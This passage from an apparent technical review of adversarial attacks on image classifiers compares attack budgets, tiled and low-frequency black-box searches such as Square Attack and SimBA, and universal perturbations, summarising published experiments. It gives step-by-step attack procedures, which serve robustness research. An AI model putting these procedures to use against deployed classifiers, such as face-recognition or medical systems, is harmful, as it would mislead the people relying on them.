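- The shortfall, κ, is the part of the attainable change that a single step fails to deliver.
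- The drift, ρ, is the additional reduction that PGD achieves beyond the single step.

The correct class stays ahead of its original runner-up after PGD if

λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0.

If the margin were exactly linear, κ and ρ would both be zero, and the attack would fail only if the image's boundary distance exceeded the budget. In the curved example, λ and κ are both 0.4 at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.05, λ drops to 0.16, but κ rises to 1, so the single step fails.

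At the ℓ2 budget of 0.25, a single step lowered the margin by less than the linear prediction in about 93% of 39,172 combinations of encoder and image, though it never raised the margin. PGD with 200 steps also failed on some images that could be fooled. For five encoders, Huang and colleagues used 500 steps to attack the images that 200 steps had not fooled. The longer attack fooled the classifier on 79 of the 283 images where κ and ρ were both above 0.7, and on none of the 478 where both were below 0.3.

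*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) compares one attack step with ten at ε = 0.1. A single step reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.48% to 17.09%, a fool rate of 79%. Ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 2.00%, a fool rate of 98%.

The X-ray audit included no PGD run, so the effect of its weak attack on the curve is uncertain, though probably large. On the five medical collections tested by Mouton and colleagues, ordinary networks kept almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. In the audit, a single step of about that size left accuracy near 60%. The networks and image sizes differ, but classifiers of medical images evidently aren't protected from a strong attack.

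Having only three classes also makes the curve gentler. An untargeted attack has only two wrong classes to choose from, and a network that answers arbitrarily when an image is badly distorted will still be right about a third of the time, which is roughly where the audit's curve ends. The small sample adds uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.2% to 69.8% for the accuracy at 0.021.

### The same ε on images of different sizes

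An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the total change it allows grows with the size of the image. For any perturbation δ of an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ2 length reaches the right-hand side when every value changes by the same amount, so changing every value by ±ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The last column of the table gives the change per value when an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is spread evenly over all the values.

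| Image | Values (d) | ℓ2 length of a full 4/255 change | ℓ2 length of a full 8/255 change | Steps per value for an even ℓ2 change of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.16 |
| 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 0.12 |

To compare how much two budgets help an attacker, it is better to match their attainable margin changes. An ℓ∞ budget ε allows a change of ε‖g‖₁, and an ℓ2 budget ε₂ allows ε₂‖g‖₂. The two are equal when

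ε₂ = ε × ‖g‖₁ ÷ ‖g‖₂.

If the gradient entries follow a bell curve, an ℓ∞ budget of ε is about as strong as an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 ε√d. A budget of 4/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph is about as strong as an ℓ2 budget of 4.9, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is about as strong as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.21/255. When a few large entries dominate the gradient, the same ℓ2 budget is equivalent to a larger ℓ∞ budget, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on the corresponding pixel values.

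*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) shows that theoretical limits on robustness depend strongly on the norm and the image size. The result covers any classifier and any class containing at most half of all possible images. For 8-bit colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula implies that perturbations of ℓ2 length 3.7 can change the label of more than 99% of the images in such a class. At 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 6.3 is enough. Two random images are about 23 apart at the smaller size and 158 at the larger, so the limit shrinks relative to the typical distance as images grow.

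The limit also depends on the number of bits per pixel value, and falls towards 3.3 as that number increases, whatever the size of the image. For ℓ∞ budgets, the formula gives a limit of 1, which is uninformative because it spans the whole range from black to white. Like the concentration theorems described earlier, this result doesn't establish how close photographs are to the boundary.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

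Ordinary image files can store pixel changes only in whole steps of 1/255. A budget of 0.01 is 2.55 steps, so it allows a change of at most two steps, or 0.0078. Rounding 2.55 to the nearest step gives three steps, or 0.0118, which exceeds the budget by 18%. An experimenter who measures the fool rate before rounding may therefore report a result for images that can't be saved within the budget.

Rounding each value to the nearest step of 1/255 erases any perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget below half a step, such as 0.375/255. An attack within such a budget works only if the attacker can pass unrounded values directly to the classifier. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can survive rounding, because the budget is large enough to change 4,064 values by one whole step each, about 2.7% of the values in a 224-by-224 photograph. Results at fractional budgets are still useful for measuring how close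 the decision boundary is.

### Where the customary budgets come from

Researchers mostly use the same budgets as earlier papers so that they can compare results. Mouton and colleagues describe 8/255 as common for natural-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. The usual budget for defended ImageNet classifiers is 4/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses this budget, and the four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were adversarially trained with it. The ImageNet budget is half as large per pixel value, but a perturbation that changes every value by the full budget is 3.5 times as large in ℓ2 norm because the images are bigger.

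Other kinds of experiment have their own conventional budgets. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, trained CLIP on perturbations of 1/255 and kept their settings consistent with earlier studies for a fair comparison. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) cites common practice for its budget of 16/255 in transfer attacks, which need a larger budget because they compute the perturbation on a different model. For query-based attacks on ImageNet, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) still uses the 0.05 budget of the 2018 and 2019 experiments described above.

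Budgets written differently can follow the same convention. The budget of 0.031 in the face-recognition tests is 8/255 rounded down, and Meunier and colleagues used 8/256 when they trained a defended CIFAR-10 network.

The larger of the usual budgets are more informative for defended classifiers than for undefended ones. At 4/255, the defended Swin-B's fool rate is 32.9%, low enough to allow comparison, while undefended CLIP's is already at its maximum. Redgrave and Czajka test at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, rather than only the usual 8/255, to see how a model's accuracy declines as the budget grows.

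### What people can see

The customary budgets are also meant to keep perturbations hard to see. Dai and Gifford point out that researchers often use a perturbation's size as a stand-in for its visibility, because visibility is hard to define formally. Gabriel and Yusuf looked at their images and judged the perturbations at 0.021 invisible, which is weaker evidence than Redgrave and Czajka's tests with human subjects.

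A perturbation's size can be a poor guide to how visible it is. Darkening every value along a one-pixel-wide line across a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.4 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 10.4, while changing every value in the photograph by 8/255 gives one with an ℓ2 norm of 12.2. The line's ℓ1 norm is also smaller, at less than a tenth of the other's. Yet anyone would notice the line, while the change of 8/255 could look like faint grain. The line is larger only in the ℓ∞ norm, by a factor of about 13.

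## How tile size changes the perturbations an attacker can use

A black-box attacker who applies the same change to all the pixels in a tile has far fewer values to search over. This makes the search faster, but it rules out every perturbation that varies within a tile, usually including the one that would lower the margin most. A white-box attacker doesn't need tiles because it can compute every pixel's gradient.

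Ilyas and colleagues introduced tiling in 2018 to make use of the similarity between neighbouring gradient entries. To measure this similarity, they computed the loss gradient for each of 5,000 ImageNet images, divided each gradient into square blocks, and replaced each entry with its block's average, averaging the three colours separately. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original stayed fairly high even for large blocks, so an attacker who knows only the block averages still has a useful guide to the gradient.

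One attack estimates a single value per tile and colour and copies it to every pixel in the tile. On Inception-v3, whose input is 299 pixels wide, it used tiles 6 pixels wide. It therefore had to estimate 7,500 values (50 × 50 tiles in three colours) instead of the 268,203 needed for individual pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the attack without tiles. Both versions reused gradient estimates from earlier steps, so the comparison shows what the tiles add. With an ℓ∞ budget, tiles cut the failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6% and the average number of queries for a successful attack from 1,781 to 1,117. With an ℓ2 budget, the failure rate fell from 30.4% to 15.5%. On VGG-16 with an ℓ2 budget, however, the tiled attack failed on 17.2% of the images, compared with 11.6% for NES, which uses neither tiles nor earlier estimates. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings on Inception-v3 and did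 not adjust them for VGG-16.

### Two meanings of "tile size"

"Tile size" can mean either the width of a tile in pixels or the number of tiles along each side of the image. Ilyas and colleagues give a tile size of 6 pixels. *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lists a tile size of 50 for the same attack on ImageNet. Both fit the same grid, because 50 tiles of about 6 pixels span 299 pixels. An experimenter who took 50 to be the width in pixels would get only six tiles per side and 108 values to choose.

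Meunier and colleagues label the same settings, 30 and 50, "number of tiles" in most of their tables and "tile size" in one. Both settings count tiles per side, since a total of 30 or 50 tiles couldn't form a square grid.

| Image width | Tiles per side | Approximate tile width | Values to choose | Values without tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 pixels | 30 | 10 pixels | 2,700 | 268,203 |
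| 299 pixels | 50 | 6 pixels | 7,500 | 268,203 |
| 224 pixels | 30 | 7.5 pixels | 2,700 | 150,528 |
| 224 pixels | 50 | 4.5 pixels | 7,500 | 150,528 |
| 32 pixels | 10 | 3.2 pixels | 300 | 3,072 |
| 32 pixels | 20 | 1.6 pixels | 1,200 | 3,072 |
| 32 pixels | 32 | 1 pixel | 3,072 | 3,072 |

Where the tile width isn't a whole number, some tiles are a pixel wider than others. In the last row, each tile is a single pixel, so the attack is not tiled.

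### What tiles cost

Under the linear approximation, changing every pixel in a tile by the same amount changes the margin by that amount times the sum of the tile's gradient entries. Call this sum G_T for tile T. The attacker does best by moving each tile by the full ε against the sign of G_T, so the attainable margin change is

ε × (|G₁| + |G₂| + …),

with one term for each tile and colour. Without tiles it is ε‖g‖₁.

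Suppose a tile of four pixels has the gradient entries 4, 3, 2 and −1. An attacker who can change each pixel separately can lower the margin by 10ε. If all four pixels must change by the same amount, the margin falls by only 8ε, because the last entry has the opposite sign to the others. If the entries are 4, −3, −2 and 1, they add up to zero, and a shared change doesn't lower the margin at all. Tiles can't increase the attainable margin change, because the sum of the entries can never exceed the sum of their absolute values.

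How much the attacker loses by tiling depends on how similar the gradient entries are within a tile. If they are all equal, nothing is lost. If they are unrelated and follow a bell curve around zero, they mostly cancel out. A tile s pixels wide has s² entries in each colour, but their sum is typically only s times the size of one entry. The attacker therefore keeps about s/s², or 1/s, of the untiled change, which is a sixth when s = 6.

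Let c be the share of the attainable margin change that the attacker keeps. An image whose boundary distance is ε* without tiles then needs a budget of ε*/c with tiles. If c is the same for every image, tiling has the same effect on a perfect attack as multiplying its budget by c:

fool rate with tiles at budget ε = fool rate without tiles at budget cε.

### What tiles gain

A random pattern of +ε and −ε has fewer independent changes to cancel each other out when it is made of tiles instead of single pixels. A random tiled pattern typically changes the margin by ε times the square root of the sum of G_T² over all tiles.

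If the gradient is constant within each tile, each G_T is s² times a single gradient entry, but the sum has only 1/s² as many terms, so the typical change is s times as large as for random pixel noise. If the gradient entries within a tile are unrelated, each G_T is only about s times as large as a single entry, and the typical change is the same as without tiles.

Between these extremes, the gain is s × c if the gradient entries and the tile sums both follow bell curves. In that case, c also equals the cosine similarity that Ilyas and colleagues measured. A tile 6 pixels wide with c = ½ halves the attainable margin change but triples the effect of a random pattern.

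Tiling helps a guided search more. The block method described earlier, which reverses one block of signs at a time and keeps the improvements, needs about d(ε*/ε)² tests. Tiling divides the number of values by s² and multiplies the boundary distance by 1/c, so it divides the number of tests by (s × c)².

The table applies these formulas to the photograph from the earlier example, which has a margin of 5 and an average gradient entry of 0.01. The budget is 0.05 and the tiles are 6 pixels wide.

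| Perturbation | Share kept (c) | Smallest budget that works | Typical margin change from a random pattern | Blocks to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pixels | 1 | 0.85/255 | 0.24 | 664 |
| Tiles, unrelated gradients | 1/6 | 5.1/255 | 0.24 | 664 |
| Tiles, partly similar gradients | 1/2 | 1.7/255 | 0.73 | 74 |
| Tiles, constant gradients | 1 | 0.85/255 | 1.5 | 18 |

In a blind search, a random pattern of single pixels has a chance of less than 10⁻⁹³ of lowering the margin by 5. With tiles and constant gradients, the chance is about 0.0003, so 10,000 tries would fool the classifier about 95% of the time. With tiles and c = ½, the chance is a few in a trillion, even though the typical change in the margin is half as large as with constant gradients.

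Tiles can also be too wide. Suppose the gradient is constant over patches L pixels wide and unrelated from one patch to the next. Widening the tiles up to L speeds up the search without raising the budget needed to fool the classifier, as long as the tile edges line up with the patches. Beyond L, c falls to about L/s, so s × c stays at about L. The search then gets no faster, but the required budget keeps growing. Real gradients don't have such sharp edges, but the best tile width should still be roughly the distance over which they stay similar.

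### Coarse and fine tiles on undefended classifiers

Meunier and colleagues compared 30 and 50 tiles per side on three undefended ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each entry below gives the fool rate, followed by the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Search method | Tiles per side | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
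| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy | 30 | 95.2%, 466 | 99.6%, 163 | 100%, 86 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy | 50 | 97.3%, 510 | 99.6%, 218 | 99.7%, 67 |
| CMA-ES, each variable separately | 30 | 97.2%, 533 | 99.0%, 263 | 99.9%, 174 |
| CMA-ES, each variable separately | 50 | 98.7%, 623 | 99.9%, 373 | 100%, 227 |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 98.9%, 589 | 99.9%, 256 | 99.9%, 176 |
| CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2%, 630 | 100%, 270 | 99.9%, 219 |
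| CMA-ES, separately, only +ε or −ε | 30 | 97.7%, 424 | 98.8%, 417 | 99.5%, 211 |
| CMA-ES, separately, only +ε or −ε | 50 | 97.4%, 485 | 99.2%, 617 | 99.6%, 345 |

On Inception-v3, finer tiles raised the fool rate for three of the four methods, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The Cauchy strategy gained the most. With 50 tiles per side, its fool rate was 93.2% at a budget of 0.03 and 97.3% at 0.05. Switching to 30 tiles per side at 0.05 lowered it to 95.2%, about the same as cutting the budget to 0.04 would have.

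With finer tiles, the Cauchy strategy's average on Inception-v3 rises from 466 to 510 queries, but this average leaves out failures, and the finer tiles let the attack succeed on more of the difficult images. The additional 2.1% of images would account for the whole increase if they took about 2,500 queries each. If every failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the average instead falls from about 924 queries with 30 tiles per side to about 766 with 50. For full CMA-ES, the averages counted this way are almost equal, at about 693 queries with 30 tiles per side and 705 with 50.

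The ResNet-50 results are clearer evidence that finer tiles slow the search. The Cauchy strategy's fool rate was 99.6% with both grids, but with the finer tiles its average number of queries rose from 163 to 218 and its median from 19 to 32. Across all three classifiers, the average rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the Cauchy strategy on VGG-16.

Fool rates changed so little because the budget was large for these classifiers. The median boundary distance of an undefended ResNet-50 is at most three pixel-value steps, and the budget here was nearly 13. Even if coarse tiles triple the distance, the boundary is still within the budget for most images.

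### Tiles on a defended classifier

Tile choice matters more when the budget is close to the boundary distance of many images. Meunier and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained, with a budget of 8/256 and up to 20,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. The table again gives the fool rate and the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Search method | 10 tiles per side | 20 tiles per side | 32 per side (single pixels) |
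| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA-ES | 30.4%, 363 | 40.2%, 1,676 | 40.2%, 2,311 |
| CMA-ES, each variable separately | 30.5%, 395 | 31.3%, 624 | 34.7%, 1,379 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy | 29.5%, 429 | 30.5%, 902 | 31.7%, 1,865 |
| Tiled attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 29.1%, 1,429 | 33.8%, 1,802 | 34.8%, 1,993 |

With 10 tiles per side, all four methods fooled the network on about 30% of the images, although they search in very different ways. This suggests that the coarse grid limited them. With 20 tiles, CMA-ES gained almost ten percentage points, while the simpler strategies gained little, probably because they couldn't make good use of the finer grid within the query limit. Without tiles, CMA-ES had no further successes and used 38% more queries.

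White-box PGD with 20 steps reached a fool rate of only 36% on this network, lower than the attack that had no access to the gradient. This PGD run therefore missed some images that could be fooled within the budget.

The larger effect of tile size here probably has more than one cause. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, so multiplying the distance by 1/c puts more of them out of reach. The images are also much smaller than ImageNet photographs, and a grid of 10 tiles per side leaves the attacker only 300 values to choose. Running the same comparison on an undefended CIFAR-10 network would have separated the two causes, but Meunier and colleagues did not do this.

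### From large squares to small ones

An attacker can change the tile size during the search. Large tiles give large margin changes early on, and smaller tiles can later find useful perturbations that the large ones missed. The parsimonious attack (Moon, An and Song, 2019) searches for the best pattern of +ε and −ε on a coarse grid, divides the tiles into smaller ones, and repeats the search. In the comparison by Meunier and colleagues, it had the highest fool rate on the defended CIFAR-10 network, at 42%, and used 1,130 queries on average.

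Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the grid altogether. Their ℓ∞ attack changes one square at a time and can place it anywhere:

1. Start with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly set to +ε or −ε in each colour.
2. Choose a random position for a square of the current width. For each colour, set all the pixels in the square to +ε or all of them to −ε, at random.
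3. Submit the image. Keep the change if it lowers the margin, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out, and make the squares smaller according to a fixed schedule.

Each square covers 5% of the image at first. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On a 224-by-224 photograph, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 18 after 200 steps, 9 after 2,000 and 3 by the end. Later squares can overlap earlier ones, so the final pattern can contain much finer detail than the first squares.

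To find out which parts of the design mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed them one at a time and attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, with ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the model on every image, so only the query counts differ. All the versions below started with the vertical stripes.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
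| Scattered at random | Independent for each pixel and colour | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent for each pixel and colour | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |

Sharing a sign halves the average for squares but barely helps for scattered pixels, as expected if only nearby pixels have similar gradients. The linear approximation doesn't explain why squares are so much better than scattered pixels even with independent signs, because those signs cancel just as much inside a square.

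Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies small filters at every position in the image. A perturbation can change a filter's output most when it covers every pixel under the filter, and a square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. With 36 changed pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete positions, compared with 14 for a 4-by-9 rectangle and 10 for a 3-by-12 rectangle.

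Square Attack was also compared with the earlier methods on undefended classifiers at the same budget. Each entry gives the failure rate within 10,000 queries and the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiled attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| CMA-ES with 50 tiles per side | 0.8%, 630 | 0.0%, 270 | 0.1%, 219 |
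| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

The difference in failure rates between Square Attack and CMA-ES is too small to mean much, since 0.3% of at most 1,000 images is no more than three. The CMA-ES figures also come from the earlier paper and a different sample. But Square Attack used far fewer queries, by a factor of about three on Inception-v3 and seven on VGG-16. Part of this reduction comes from starting with stripes. Starting from random noise instead raised ResNet-50's average from 73 to 91 queries and its median from 11 to 26.

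### Searching low spatial frequencies

An attacker who wants to avoid the sharp edges of tiles can build the perturbation from waves instead, which also reduces the number of values to search. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of cosine waves, from very broad ones to ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The attacker can use only the broad waves, which have low spatial frequencies, and search for the best amplitude of each.

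Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how much this restriction hinders a white-box attacker. They restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation, to the lowest frequencies in each direction. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to ℓ2 lengths for a 224-by-224 photograph.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Values to choose | Success rate | ℓ2 length | Expected length for unrelated gradients |
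| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 | 16 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 | 33 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 | 65 |

Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies leaves as many values as a grid of tiles 8 pixels wide. If the gradient entries were unrelated, this restriction would require a perturbation eight times as long, but the perturbation was only 1.6 times as long, so c is about 0.63. Random low-frequency noise should then move the margin about five times as far as random pixel noise of the same length. Guo and colleagues did find that random noise worked best with about the lowest eighth of the frequencies and worst with all of them.

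This estimate of c is rough because the attack in this test wasn't finding the shortest perturbations. PGD fools many undefended classifiers at an ℓ2 length of 0.25. The test still shows that the restriction can become too tight. With only 147 values, even an attack that could compute the gradient failed on 44% of the images.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies reduced the number of queries needed in black-box attacks. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, starts with a misclassified noise image and moves it towards the original photograph while keeping it misclassified. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries needed to get within an ℓ2 distance of 12.3 fell from 4,020 to 1,128 with low frequencies. Roughly half of this fourfold reduction may come from another change, because the low-frequency version used one query per step instead of two. For targeted NES,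 with the lower half of the frequencies and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 queries, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

The best range of frequencies varied from image to image. For the boundary attack, the researchers therefore ran several ranges side by side, from the lowest quarter to the lowest thirty-second, and repeatedly dropped the less successful half of the runs until one range remained.

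### SimBA and SimBA-DCT

A year later, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined low frequencies with a much simpler search, which they called SimBA. It uses a set of directions at right angles to one another and works through them in random order:

1. Pick a direction that the attack has not tried, move the image along it by 0.2 in ℓ2 length, and submit the result.
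2. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the move.
3. Otherwise, try the same move in the opposite direction, and keep it if the probability falls.
4. If neither move helps, discard the direction. Continue with the next one until the label changes.

Because the directions are at right angles, the ℓ2 length after T accepted moves is exactly 0.2√T. Each direction is one colour channel of one pixel in plain SimBA and a low-frequency wave in SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out of directions, so it also moves from coarse patterns to finer ones.

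Adding or subtracting the wave lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the low-frequency waves, compared with 73% for single-pixel changes. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 582 queries, compared with 944 for SimBA. Its perturbations were also shorter on average (3.06 compared with 3.98), but it succeeded on slightly fewer images (97.8% compared with 98.6%).

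The drop in success rate was larger for targeted attacks. SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for SimBA, but it succeeded on 96.5% of the images, while SimBA succeeded on all of them. As with coarse tiles, restricting the search reduced the number of queries needed for typical images but made the attack fail on some difficult ones.

On CIFAR-10, low frequencies didn't help. Both versions reached every target class, averaging 353 queries for SimBA-DCT and 322 for SimBA. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images, which have far fewer values to search.

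SimBA's limit of 10,000 iterations allows an ℓ2 length of up to 20, so its success rates don't come from a fixed small budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the length to 5 and found that SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images for ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception-v3, while an ℓ2 version of Square Attack failed on 0.7% and 7.1%. They point out that SimBA can't correct a poor move later, because all its remaining directions are at right angles to that move.

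### Which methods replaced fixed tiles

Qin and colleagues reran most of these attacks in 2021 as part of a study of defenses. The table gives their results for an undefended Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget. For the attack by Ilyas and colleagues and for Square Attack, it shows the best of the three settings they report.

| Attack | Failure rate | Median queries | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
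| Tiled attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 5.0% | 142 | 903 |
| SignHunter | 5.6% | 108 | 557 |
| Parsimonious attack | 2.7% | 258 | 853 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 23 | 247 |

Square Attack again performed best in tests by Qin and colleagues, who had not designed it. They also varied the size of its first squares. The attack failed on 0.3% of the images when these squares covered 10% of the image, 5% when they covered 30%, and 8% when they covered half. The median number of queries rose from 23 to 40 and then 66. Although the attack shrinks its squares as it runs, it can still waste too many queries on coarse patterns if the first squares are large.

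Square Attack has since become the query-based attack in AutoAttack, which researchers still used in 2026. In the face-recognition tests described earlier, the attack that defeated both undefended networks without using a gradient was therefore Square Attack.

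## How a single pattern fools many images

An attacker can reuse one perturbation on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed one pattern of pixel changes from a sample of photographs. Adding it to 50,000 new photographs changed the classifier's labels for most of them. They call this pattern a universal perturbation. Once the attacker has it, they can attack a new photograph by adding the pattern, without computing a gradient or querying the classifier.

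### Building the pattern

To compute the pattern, the attacker needs the network's gradients and a sample of images, but not the images' correct labels. The algorithm starts with a pattern v that is zero everywhere and goes through the sample one image at a time:

1. Add v to the image. If this already changes the network's label, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to look for the smallest further change, in ℓ2 length, that takes the perturbed image across the decision boundary.
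3. Add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back inside, as in PGD. For an ℓ2 budget, this means shrinking the whole pattern.
5. At the end of the sample, count how many labels v changes. If the share is below the target, go through the sample again.

Several passes over the images help because a change that fools one image can stop the pattern from fooling an earlier one. The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest pattern that works, and the result depends on the order of the images. Five orders gave five different patterns for the same network, with cosine similarities of at most 0.1.

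With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budgets were 10/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.8 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget is about 4% of the ℓ2 norm of an average photograph. The sample contained 10,000 ImageNet training images. The table gives the share of the 50,000 new images whose predicted labels changed.

| Network | Its own pattern, ℓ2 length 7.8 | Its own pattern, 10/255 | VGG-19's pattern, 10/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
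| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

The rates on the sample were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the patterns hardly overfitted. Even a sample of 500 images, fewer than one per class, gave a pattern that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. An attacker can also compute the pattern on one network and use it on another, with less success (last column).

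These percentages include images that the network had already mislabelled, so they are not quite fool rates. Suppose a network labels 78% of the images correctly and a pattern changes 84% of all its labels. If the labels of all the mislabelled images changed, the pattern fooled the network on only 62 of the 78 correctly labelled images in every hundred, a fool rate of 79.5%. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images tend to be closer to the boundary, so the true fool rates are probably a little below the figures in the table.

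Training on the patterns gave little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs, adding one of ten precomputed patterns to about half of the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels. After a second round of this training, the figure was 80.0%.

### Why one direction works for many images

Under the linear approximation, how much a pattern lowers an image's margin depends on how well it aligns with that image's gradient. If the gradients of different photographs were unrelated, any fixed pattern would be nearly perpendicular to almost all of them and would do little better than random noise.

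Random noise of ℓ2 length 7.8 changed about 10% of CaffeNet's labels, while the universal pattern changed 85%. A perturbation fitted to one photograph also did far worse than the universal pattern when the researchers added it to other photographs at a similar length. The researchers explain this by arguing that the directions to the nearest decision boundary are correlated across images.

To test this, they computed the shortest perturbation they could find for each of many photographs, scaled the perturbations to the same length, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These values fell quickly, whereas they fall slowly for random columns, which suggests that most of the perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

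The researchers then drew a random pattern from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these directions and tested it on photographs not used in the calculation. At the same ℓ2 length of 7.8, it changed nearly 38% of the labels, almost four times as many as unrestricted noise.

Simple geometry gives a similar number. The paper's figures imply a typical boundary distance of about 0.20 for this network. A random pattern in a 100-dimensional space typically extends 0.78, a tenth of its length, along any given direction in that space. About half the images would move the wrong way, and some of the others not far enough, so about 40% would cross the boundary. The close agreement must be partly luck, because the space can't contain every image's shortest route to the boundary and boundary distances vary between images.

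However, a shared subspace isn't enough to guarantee a pattern that fools the network on nearly every image. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the boundary is a straight line, so the shortest routes to it from all images are parallel. But a pattern that pushes cats across the line pushes dogs further from it, so it can fool the classifier on only one of the two classes.

With a thousand classes, an attacker can fool many images with one pattern by pushing them all towards the same class. In a linear classifier, adding a pattern changes each logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. If the pattern raises the logit for "macaw" by 10 relative to all the others, images already classified as macaws keep their label, and every other image whose top class leads "macaw" by less than 10 is now classified as a macaw too.

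### The few labels that fooled images receive

Deep networks behave somewhat like this. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received once the universal pattern was added. The arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to one label. Among the paper's twelve example photographs, "Indian elephant", "African grey" (a parrot) and "macaw" each appear twice as the new label.

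The algorithm doesn't target any particular label, so these dominant labels emerge on their own. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but they did not measure the regions.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, ran DenseNet-121 on a universal pattern by itself. The network labelled the whole pattern "safe" and smaller regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They also cite earlier work in which the pattern influenced the logits more than the photograph underneath did. A universal perturbation therefore acts rather like a second picture that people can barely see but that strongly affects the network's output.

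### How much more budget a shared pattern needs

A shared pattern has to be much larger than one fitted to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 for most images on the 0-to-255 scale, which they put at √d times the boundary distance. For a 224-by-224 photograph, √d is 388, so the boundary distance is about 52, or 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. The universal pattern has a length of 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 39 times the boundary distance. If the directions that fool different images had nothing in common, the factor would be closer to 388.

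An ℓ2 distance of 0.20 is roughly equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16/255, by the rule of thumb from the section on budgets. The universal pattern's budget of 10/255 is about 60 times that.

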